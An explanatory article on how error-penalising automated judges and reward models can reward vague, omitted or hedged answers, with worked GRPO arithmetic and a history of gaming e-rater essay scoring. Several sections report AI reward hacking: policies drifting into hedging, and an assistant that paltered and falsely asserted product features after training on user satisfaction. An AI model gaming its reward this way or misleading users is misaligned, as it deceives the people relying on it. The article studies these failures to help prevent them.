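# Automated reasoning judges that reward saying less

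## How an automated judge's score shapes what a model says

An automated judge is a program that evaluates text, usually by giving it a numerical score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use judges to test finished models and to train models by making high-scoring answers more likely. People sometimes do this work too, but they read slowly, and a training run needs a very large number of evaluations.

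Many judges take points off for errors, which is mostly a good idea. But an answer can be free of errors either because it gets things right or because it contains very little that could be wrong. If a judge's score does not separate the two, vague or incomplete answers will score well, and a model trained on those scores may drift towards them. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether this happens in practice.

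### Kinds of judge

A reward model turns an answer into a single number. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), developers usually add a small scoring layer to a language model and train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, writes the training loss as $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the preferred answer's score, $r_l$ is the rejected answer's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts their difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss has no separate term for errors, so a reward model penalises them only to the extent that whoever chose between the answers did.

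An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. The developer can write the error penalty into that prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the method credibility by finding that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Many LLM judges are given both answers together, whereas *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that a reward model scores each answer separately and the one with the higher score is preferred.

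The critics in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) take a question and an answer and write comments on what is wrong with the answer, each attached to a quotation from it. Contractors then rated the critiques for comprehensiveness and for invented bugs and nitpicks. The format slightly favors comments about false sentences over comments about missing ones, because a missing sentence can't be quoted.

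A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it. In the standard version, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each step is labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used such a model to pick the best of 500 sampled solutions to each problem, and it picked better than reward models trained only on outcomes. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

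### From score to behaviour

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen while I am on warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model produces four answers, and a judge scores each out of ten (the scores here are invented).

| Sampled answer | Score | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and correct | 5 | +1 |
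| Vague: some painkillers may not suit everyone | 6 | +2 |
| Detailed, with one wrong detail | 3 | −1 |
| "Yes, that is fine" | 2 | −2 |

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the judge favors vague answers, the user gets a vague one, even though the model itself has not changed. A bigger N makes this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that more samples make it easier to find an output that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

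Reinforcement learning changes the model, called the policy in this setting. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of the others (*COPO*, 2025). How strongly it does so depends on the answer's "advantage", which *RePO* (2025) defines as the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 5, 6, 3 and 2, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so the advantages are +0.63, +1.26, −0.63 and −1.26.

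In this round, the detailed, correct answer also gains probability. But once training has made the two wrong answers rare, a typical group might contain two detailed answers scoring 5 and two vague ones scoring 6. The mean is then 5.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the detailed answers get an advantage of −1 and the vague ones +1. The detailed, correct answer now loses probability even though its score hasn't changed. The size of the gap hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation would also give −1 and +1 for scores of 5 and 5.1. The scores have no effect only when every answer in the group gets the same one.

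Small differences in score between equally good answers can steer training, and real reward models produce many of them. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a question with several right answers. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won, but one widely used reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who had not won, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

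The same team then deliberately trained reward models to favor hedging. In most of the training pairs, the preferred answer did the task correctly and the rejected one did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used more words like "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained against the 20% version first got better at its tasks and then got worse, while its hedging kept increasing. Early in training, it answered a riddle with "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". Eighty steps later, it was attaching "possibly" to almost every clause. The decline was milder when 10% of the pairs favored hedging.

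This is good evidence that a judge's preference for hedging makes the model hedge more, at least for the one 8-billion-parameter model and one algorithm tested. It isn't evidence of where such a preference would come from, since the experimenters put it there. A judge can also acquire the preference by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred responses in a control set of training pairs happened to contain more hedging. Training on that set raised the correlation between the reward model's preferences and hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. The initial 0.07 means that the reward model barely responded to hedging before this training, though its preferences did track length, with a correlation of 0.34.

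### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward (the score) and a true reward (what the score was meant to measure) form a hackable pair if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks those two the other way round.

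In one published example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the second robot does twice as much useful work. A judge that checks the statements in an answer but has no list of what the answer should contain is much like the attic-only proxy.

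*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks of a flawed score from hacks of a flawed environment, such as a bug in a simulator. Saying less to get a higher score from a judge would be the first kind, because the model breaks no rules but is rewarded for the wrong thing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a policy against a proxy reward model affects its true score. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxies on its preference labels. They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point using a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and initial policies. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score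 therefore rises until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Taken at face value, this means that when data is the constraint, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to its fourth power, from ten thousand comparisons to ten quadrillion, for example. In practice, developers will always be optimising against a flawed judge. These curves show how large the resulting loss is, but its form depends on the judge's particular flaws, which may favour padding, flattery or vagueness.

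### Four ways of saying less

Here is the warfarin question again, with five answers. None contains a false statement.

| Kind | Answer | Words | Firm claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | You should avoid ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. If you need a painkiller, paracetamol is usually the safer choice. | 31 | 3 |
| Brief | No. Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer. | 13 | 3 |
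| Incomplete | If you need a painkiller while you are taking warfarin, paracetamol is usually the safer choice. | 16 | 1 |
| Vague | This can depend on a number of factors. Some painkillers may interact with some blood thinners in certain people, and views on the matter can differ, so it could be worth taking care and perhaps looking into it further. | 39 | 0 |
| Abstaining | I don't know. | 3 | 0 |

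Brevity means making the same claims in fewer words, while omission means leaving some claims out. The incomplete answer is true and useful, but it doesn't tell someone who took ibuprofen this morning about bleeding. Vagueness, or hedging, means staying on topic but weakening the claims until almost nothing could refute them. Abstention means giving no answer. The vague answer is the longest of the five, so a word count wouldn't detect its vagueness.

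Models sometimes give wordy answers that commit to little. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions that could be answered in a few words and told them to be as concise as possible. When asked for the size of a dataset of 3,029 items, one model replied, "It is very large". On questions about scientific papers, replies of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) contained on average 20 percentage points less of the correct answer than shorter replies. The models' probabilities also showed more uncertainty in longer replies. Hard questions probably cause both the wordiness and the errors, so these results do not show that length makes answers worse, but they do show that a longer answer does not necessarily commit to more.

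The four are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because it commits to a direction. It counts an evasive "neither" to a question with two options as an abstention. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines hedging as any opposing argument, statement of uncertainty or caveat that qualifies the position, which would include much of what a careful expert says. Hedging rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

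### When saying less is right

A model should say so when it doesn't know the answer, and models currently do this too little. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but a reader could not rely on this difference, since 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. It would be an improvement if models hedged more when they don't know the answer, but a judge that increases hedging everywhere would not achieve this.

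Nikulkov trained a reward model whose score can be read after every word, and tried it on "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" got the highest final score, which seems fair, since extra words sometimes add nothing. But when he added the true remark that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, the score dropped as the remark began and recovered only partly once it had turned out to be true. The lost points don't matter for this question, but they would if the remark had been a warning about bleeding. This is a single example from one model, but it is what we would expect to see if the score penalized taking a risk.

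Saying less is a fault when the model leaves out something it knows and the reader needs. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions with two possible answers on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, about a third of the abstentions withheld an answer the model knew, and the others look honest.

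Omission may be the most harmful of the four, because the reader cannot see it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop in which an assistant advised buyers. They scored its replies for "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement) and "paltering" (true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks). After the assistant was trained on users' immediate satisfaction, paltering hurt buyers' decisions nearly twice as much as before training and more than any other habit they measured, while weasel words no longer had a detectable effect.

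### The claim to test

The same experiment is also the clearest reason not to assume the answer, because training made both weasel words and bold, unsupported claims more common. When the assistant had no information about a feature the buyer wanted, it asserted that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. Buyers who rate a conversation on the spot cannot penalize an error they have not discovered, and a confident yes pleases them. A judge that catches errors might instead push models toward hedging. Some builders already expect this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images by checking their claims, reduces the reward for excess hedges so that a policy cannot use them to game the judge. This is a precaution and does not show that such a judge increases hedging.

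The claim is that if two answers are equally accurate and differ only in how much they commit to, a judge that penalises errors will give the higher score to the one that commits to less. The claim is also that training a model on that judge moves the model toward answers that commit to less.

Testing the first half of the claim requires counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single feature, such as vagueness. This half is false if judges with an error penalty score the firm version at least as high as the vague one. It is also false if the same judge favours vagueness just as much without the penalty, since the preference must then have another source, as it did in the planted experiment. The second half is false if a policy trained on such a judge still makes as many supported claims as before, just as firmly, on questions it can answer.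 Someone other than the training judge has to count those claims, because a judge that overlooks missing content in training will overlook it again in the final evaluation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls a test circular when the same family of judge supplies both the reward and the final evaluation.

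## What people exploited in essay-scoring software

Testing companies used automated judges long before AI developers did. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. E-rater takes points off for errors, and ETS has published how it works, so students and critics have had a reason to look for weaknesses and the information to find them. The exploits people found mostly made essays longer, and often emptier, although we would expect shorter essays if penalising errors makes people say less.

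### How e-rater computes a score

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version of e-rater, an essay-scoring program. The program measures ten features that tend to go with good writing and combines them into a score, without understanding the essay.

Four of the features count errors in grammar (a verb that disagrees with its subject), usage (a wrong article), mechanics (a misspelling) and style (an overused word). To find grammatical errors, the software looks for pairs of neighbouring words that appear much less often in edited prose than expected.

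Two features concern structure. Organisation compares the essay with a five-paragraph template of an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. An essay loses credit for missing parts but gains none for a fourth main point. Development is the average length of the parts in words.

The remaining four features concern vocabulary. E-rater measures how rare and how long the essay's words are. It also compares them with the words in earlier essays on the same question, to find which score level the essay most resembles and how similar it is to the best essays.

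No feature measures truth. An essay that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1966 loses nothing, as long as it spells Hastings correctly.

The score is a weighted average of the features, $S = a + b\sum_k w_k z_k$. Here $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which the essay beats the average on feature $k$ (so more errors mean a lower value), and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. The constants $a$ and $b$ shift and scale the results to match the mean and spread of a human rater's scores. ETS can choose the weights by judgement, or fit them to bring the program's scores as close as possible to human scores for the same essays. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports fitted weights for three exam tasks, which add up as follows.

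| Features | GRE argument | GRE issue | TOEFL independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and development | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| The four kinds of error | 14% | 22% | 25% |
| Rare words and long words | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Similarity to earlier essays | 20% | 11% | 6% |

Errors carry at most a quarter of the weight in an essay's score. Organisation and development carry nearly three-fifths, and both are closely related to length. Organisation is measured by the number of parts in the essay and development by their average length, so multiplying the two gives the length of the essay.

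With these weights, e-rater agreed with a human rater on the GRE issue task slightly more than two human raters agreed with each other. Its agreement was 0.76 or 0.77, depending on the version, compared with 0.74 between humans. (The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones.) But high agreement alone doesn't make a program a valid test of writing. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that looked only at length would agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, yet would clearly not be a valid test.

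### Two ways to lower an error rate

Long essays contain more errors than short ones, so e-rater divides the number of errors by the number of words. A writer can therefore lower the error rate without correcting anything, either by cutting a passage dense with errors or by adding error-free padding. For example, an essay with six grammatical errors in 300 words has an error rate of 2%. Deleting a 60-word passage with three of those errors leaves three in 240 words, or 1.25%. Adding 180 error-free words instead gives six errors in 480 words, which is also 1.25%.

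E-rater's actual formula breaks this tie in favour of padding. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which skews the distribution of error rates. To correct for this, the program adds one to the error count before dividing, then takes the logarithm.

| Version of the essay | Errors | Words | Plain rate | Rate with one added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 300 | 2.00% | 2.33% |
| After cutting | 3 | 240 | 1.25% | 1.67% |
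| After padding | 6 | 480 | 1.25% | 1.46% |

The added error raises the error rate most for short texts. A flawless 50-word essay gets an adjusted rate of 2%, the same as a 300-word essay with five errors. Attali and Burstein made the change for statistical reasons, but it also slightly penalizes short essays.

If an essay has $E$ errors in $W$ words, deleting a passage with $e$ errors in $w$ words can still lower the adjusted rate. This happens whenever $e/w > (E+1)/W$, meaning the passage's error rate is higher than the essay's adjusted rate. The 60-word passage above qualifies, at 5% against 2.33%. Deleting a sentence with no errors always raises the rate.

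However, the deletion also shortens or removes one of the essay's parts, which lowers the scores for development or organisation. Those scores carry most of the weight, and padding raises them. If the formula instead subtracted a fixed number of points per error, without dividing by length or giving credit for development, padding would gain nothing and cutting any passage with an error in it would raise the score. The same penalty can therefore encourage long essays or short ones, depending on the rest of the formula.

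### Long words and fluent nonsense

In the first published attempt to fool e-rater, in 2001, ETS researchers asked experts in writing and in language technology to produce essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that the experts found it easier to get a score that was too high. They could do so by repeating the same paragraphs over and over. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of the program flag such essays.

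The best-known critic of essay-scoring software is Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Time magazine described one of his tests, an essay on why college tuition costs so much. Perelman blamed greedy teaching assistants and wrote that they enjoyed private jets, holidays in the South Seas and starring roles in films. The scoring program E-rater gave the essay its highest score.

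In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that turns one to three keywords into a whole essay of grammatical nonsense (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). They designed it largely around the published features of e-rater and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week. A typical sentence describes knowledge as "vehemently and boisterously contemporary". All four scoring programs they were able to test gave the essays high marks.

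Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the scores that e-rater gave 38 of these essays on a GRE practice website, where the top score is 6. Grouping the essays by length shows how much word count mattered.

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 words | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 words | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Students who write longer essays often write better ones too, so with real essays it is hard to tell whether length itself earns a high score. BABEL essays avoid this problem because they are all equally meaningless. Perelman made the longer ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords, but the website would not score a 1,071-word essay because it was too long.

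Conversely, a short text could score badly. According to Perelman, Mark Shermis, a prominent advocate of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, and it got only 2s and 3s.

The preference for length came partly from the human scores used to fit the weights. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (Perelman) compared writing tests with different time limits. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes. This fell to about 20% with an hour and 10% or less with 72 hours. Writing a lot about an unfamiliar topic in 25 minutes takes some skill, so weights fitted to such essays will favour length heavily. When Attali (2007) gave every feature the same weight in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, the scores' correlation with length dropped significantly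 and they stayed just as reliable.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's answer

Cahill and colleagues replied on ETS's behalf with a detector. They first confirmed the problem by generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version, which added measures of coherence and grammaticality, lowered many scores to 3, but the team acknowledged that the scores were still much too high.

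They suggested that the essays did well because e-rater uses the value of each feature without checking whether it is normal. BABEL's words were so rare that its vocabulary measurements did not overlap with those of genuine essays. A weighted average gives more credit for such an extreme value, but a detector can treat it as a warning.

The team trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to separate BABEL essays from genuine ones with similar scores. It made no mistakes on a test set of 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 genuine ones. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, where it flagged fewer than a hundred. Human raters had already given all but one of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score, so the detector does almost no harm to honest students.

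The researchers also tried a more general method, which measured how closely related in meaning an essay's words are by comparing every pair of content words and averaging the results. Genuine essays averaged between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on the task, and BABEL essays about 0.09. On four of the five tasks the two groups hardly overlapped. This method would also catch random nonsense from other sources, but probably not ordinary padding, because an essay that makes the same point five times uses closely related words throughout.

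Perelman answered that the detector solves a problem nobody has, because students cannot run BABEL in an exam hall. They can, however, memorise impressive words and learn to inflate their prose, and he thinks the detector would almost certainly miss this. Cahill and colleagues concede that partly nonsensical essays are harder to identify than BABEL's.

In an earlier ETS experiment, which both sides cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that this means swapping ten words in a 200-word essay, far fewer than a determined student could manage. BABEL is certainly a stronger treatment. Still, the experiment suggests that a coached student would gain little from small doses of fancy vocabulary alone. One would expect this from the weights, since rare and long words together carry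 less than a tenth of the total.

ETS researchers also found that e-rater scored real GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested this might be because coaching schools teach students to memorise long, well-formed passages that a human reader would recognise as slightly off topic. Another possible cause, according to Perelman, is that the software misses more than half of all errors with articles. If Chinese students make many such errors, e-rater would overrate their essays even without coaching. The score gap alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

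Most of these tricks, including repeated paragraphs, memorised passages and BABEL essays, make an essay longer but tell the reader little or nothing more. The writers were saying less, measured by the number of claims they made. The tuition essay is an exception because it made many firm claims, although they were ridiculous. E-rater's error penalty did not discourage such claims either, because it applies only to surface features of the language.

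### Whether marking errors makes people write less

Students who expect to lose marks for errors might still play safe by avoiding a difficult construction, choosing a word they know how to spell, or stopping early. Calculating how cuts affect a score shows that this can sometimes help.

None of the e-rater studies tested whether people write differently when errors carry a larger penalty. To test this, researchers would have to tell some writers that the penalty is large and others that it is small, then compare their essays. The studies examined how the software responds to texts, and the deceptive essays were written by experts trying to beat it, who may not behave like nervous students.

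These studies show that students had strong reasons not to keep their essays short and simple. A shorter essay loses credit for development, and simpler words lose credit for vocabulary. The software also misses many of the errors it is meant to penalize. Perelman cites research in which ETS's classroom version of e-rater found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors, so a student who avoided prepositions for fear of the software would gain very little.

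Perelman argues that the hidden aim of many timed writing tests is to provoke errors and count them, but he describes the ideal result of such a test as a long text with few errors. The evidence that error marking makes people write shorter or simpler essays is therefore weak, at least for exams scored this way. The evidence might be stronger in classrooms where a teacher circles every mistake and gives no credit for length.

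### Language models as essay graders

An LLM judge can grade an essay without any fitted weights, from a prompt containing the exam question, the marking criteria and the essay. It doesn't use e-rater's formula, with its division by length and explicit credit for development, so it is no longer obvious which qualities of an essay raise the score.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six models in this way: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. They used three sets of essays that people had already scored. Two sets, from the ASAP collection, are by American school students, and the third, DREsS, is by undergraduates learning English.

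| Essay set | Essays | Average length | Agreement between two people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Task 1 (letters about computers) | 1,783 | 410 words | 0.72 | below 0.30 |
| ASAP Task 7 (stories about patience) | 1,569 | 192 words | 0.72 | below 0.30 |
| DREsS | 1,917 | 361 words | one rater only | 0.34 at best |

Agreement here again means quadratic weighted kappa. The models did much worse than e-rater had done on its own exams. The comparison is partly unfair, because ETS had fitted e-rater to human scores and the language models had seen none. Showing them two scored examples sometimes helped a little. The models were somewhat better at ranking essays than at choosing the right score. Llama 3's scores on the computer letters correlated at 0.57 with human scores, so part of the disagreement came from using the scale differently.

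Compared with human raters, the models tended to overrate short or undeveloped essays and underrate long, well-developed ones that contained minor errors. The team read essays on which the models and the human raters disagreed strongly. Of these essays, many with low human scores were readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models often gave them slightly higher marks, with comments that they had at least addressed the question. Every essay with the top human score contained something that an automatic grammar checker flagged, most often a spelling mistake. Human raters had overlooked or excused these, but the models mentioned them in their comments and gave lower marks.

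This is roughly what one would expect from a judge that rewards saying less. A long, ambitious essay leaves more room for error, and the models seem to penalize errors more heavily than people do.

The comments that accompanied the scores suggest how this might happen. Mathew and colleagues sorted them into praise and criticism of different qualities. For the stories about patience, no more than 10% of any model's praise concerned conventions such as spelling and punctuation, while criticism was spread more evenly across qualities. If the scores follow the same pattern, spelling errors lower a score but correct spelling does little to raise it, so adding text mostly risks lowering the score.

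But the graders differed in which comments best predicted their scores. The team found this by training a simpler model to predict each grader's scores from its praise and criticism. For GPT-3.5, the best predictors were criticisms of conventions, style and organisation. For GPT-4.1, praise for the essay's ideas dominated, and GPT-5 mini was somewhere in between. Writers have a reason to include more ideas when scores depend mainly on praise for ideas, and to leave out anything that might be criticised when scores depend mainly on criticism. The comments were correlated with the scores but may not have caused them.

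### Short essays or a squeezed scale

A less interesting explanation for the main finding is that the models avoided very high and very low scores. Mathew and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this themselves. The models tended to score weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower, and the difference changed roughly linearly across the scale.

A grader that ignores length can still seem to favour short essays if it pulls scores toward the middle of the scale. If it always goes halfway from the middle of a six-point scale to the human score, an essay that people gave 1 gets 2.25, which is 1.25 points too high, and an essay that people gave 6 gets 4.75, which is 1.25 points too low. On the computer letters, essays with higher human scores were also much longer, so this grader would seem to overrate short essays and underrate long ones.

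Some of this squeezing would appear even if the grader were a second human. The study grouped essays by the score one person gave them, and the lowest-scoring essays include some that person graded unusually harshly, which another reader would usually score higher. The correlation between the two human raters on the ASAP essays was 0.72, so if one rater puts an essay two standard deviations below average, the other will on average put it only about 1.4 below. Plotting the second rater's scores in the same way as the models' would show how much of the squeezing is specific to models.

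The models did not always overrate weak essays. On the computer letters, Llama 3, Llama 4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 stayed fairly close to human raters on the lowest-scoring essays. On the stories, most models gave lower scores than people at almost every level. The study also did not vary the length of an essay while keeping the rest the same, so its results don't show how a particular student's score would have changed if they had written less. A simple experiment would be to take well-developed essays with a few errors, delete the passages that contain the errors, and have the models grade both versions. If the shorter version scores higher and human readers prefer the longer one, the models reward saying less.

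The six models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the study's numbers may not apply to newer models. But the study found no steady improvement from one generation to the next, so it would be rash to assume that newer models are free of the problem.

### Harshness about grammar

The other half of the finding, that models give minor errors more weight than people do, has better support. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) had already reported it for GPT-3.5 and Llama. Both models gave lower scores than human raters, and GPT-3.5 was the harsher of the two. Human raters tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar. The models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to take them into account. But no single feature, including length and the number of mistakes,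 correlated strongly with either the human or the model scores.

It is also not independent confirmation, because Kundu and Barbosa co-wrote the 2026 study and used the same two ASAP tasks.

*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented at a conference in April 2026, provides similar evidence. It compared human ratings of 505 English essays by Chinese high school students with ratings from the model Qwen. Overall scores were highly consistent, much more so than in the study by Mathew and colleagues. But Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays, while people tolerated minor errors and paid more attention to content and presentation. In Qwen's ratings, complex vocabulary could make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling. A student seeking a high score from Qwen would therefore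 do better to write elaborately than to keep the essay short and avoid mistakes.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, a family of downloadable models from OpenAI, on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Each model graded each collection twice, once with a short prompt that only named the qualities to grade and once with a full marking guide. In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score was lower than the human average.

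The size of the bias varied with the model and the prompt. With the full guide, Llama 3.1 70B scored essays 0.05 points below human raters on a six-point scale, while the larger GPT-OSS model scored them 0.68 below. With the short prompt, the gaps were 0.39 and 1.47. But the full guide made Llama 3.1 70B harsher when it had to score six separate qualities in essays by English learners, moving its average bias from −0.66 to −0.83. Across models, the large and stable negative biases were on qualities such as grammar and conventions.

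Kucia and colleagues also worked out how many human-scored essays someone would need to detect such a bias. They looked for the smallest sample at which a 95% confidence interval for the average bias excludes zero. They computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the scored essays, with replacement, and measuring how much the average bias varies between them. If the bias is $b$ and the differences between model and human scores have standard deviation $s$, the required number is roughly $(1.96\,s/b)^2$. For example, if $s$ were 0.8 points, it would take about 10 essays to detect a bias of half a point and about 246 to detect a bias of a tenth of a point. In the study, very small samples were often enough to reveal the harshness about grammar and similar qualities, while biases on content and organisation typically needed much larger ones.

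They recommend using such a sample to estimate the bias and then correcting the model's scores by that amount. This is cheap and sensible for a school that wants fair grades, but it would not correct a preference for saying less, because adding the same number of points to every essay doesn't change their ranking.

For the same reason, harshness alone is no reason to expect shorter answers from a model trained on these scores. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a judge that takes half a point off everything, or squeezes all its scores towards the middle by the same proportion, produces the same training signal as one that does neither. A penalty would favour shorter answers if it grew with length while quality stayed the same, for example because the judge took off points for each error it noticed without adjusting for how much the writer attempted. E-rater adjusts for this by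 dividing the number of errors by the number of words, but a typical grading prompt doesn't tell a language model to do so.

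## When a penalty for errors makes silence pay

A grader that deducts points for every error it notices gives a writer a reason to stop early only when the next sentence is likely to lose more points than it gains. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens for any answer made up of separate claims or steps, and judges that look similar turn out to reward quite different behaviour.

### The break-even probability

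Suppose a judge adds $v$ points for each right claim and subtracts $c$ points for each wrong one. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being right changes a model's expected score by $pv - (1-p)c$, which is positive only if $p > c/(v+c)$. When $p$ is lower than that, the model scores higher on average by leaving the claim out.

A judge might score the chatbot's answer to the question about ibuprofen and warfarin by giving 1 point for each right claim and taking off 4 for each wrong one. A claim then raises the score on average only if the chatbot is more than 80% sure of it. If it is 95% sure that paracetamol is usually safer, saying so adds 0.75 points on average. If it is 60% sure of a figure for the extra risk of bleeding, giving the figure loses 1 point on average.

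The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $v$. A judge that takes off ten points for an error can still encourage long answers if it gives a hundred points for a correct claim, because the threshold is only 9%. If a judge takes off one point for an error and gives a tenth of a point for a correct claim, the threshold is 91%.

If the judge only subtracts points for errors, $v$ is zero and the threshold is 100%, so every claim that is less than certain lowers the expected score. An answer with ten claims, each 97% likely to be right, contains 0.3 errors and loses $0.3c$ on average, while an empty answer loses nothing. A long answer with no errors only ties with the empty one, so the scoring gives the model no incentive to attempt it.

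The training method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately uses a threshold of this kind. Its reward is the sum of $z_k - \epsilon$ over all claims, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\epsilon$ is a small fixed penalty. A correct claim therefore adds $1-\epsilon$ and an incorrect one subtracts $\epsilon$, so a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above $\epsilon$. Without the penalty, the model could raise its reward by making many claims, including ones in which it had little confidence. An answer that fails a check of its format, relevance, verifiability or faithfulness gets −1 regardless of its claims, which should make it hard to score well by dodging the question.

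### Factual precision

Many fact-checking judges have no explicit penalty for errors. They report factual precision, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) computes as the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Dividing by the total number of claims still acts as a penalty, because an unsupported claim increases the total but not the number supported.

If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported changes the expected precision from $F/T$ to $(F+p)/(T+1)$. This is an increase only if $p > F/T$, meaning the new claim is more likely to be supported than the existing claims are on average. When 9 out of 10 claims are supported, adding one that is 80% likely to be supported lowers the expected precision from 0.900 to 0.891.

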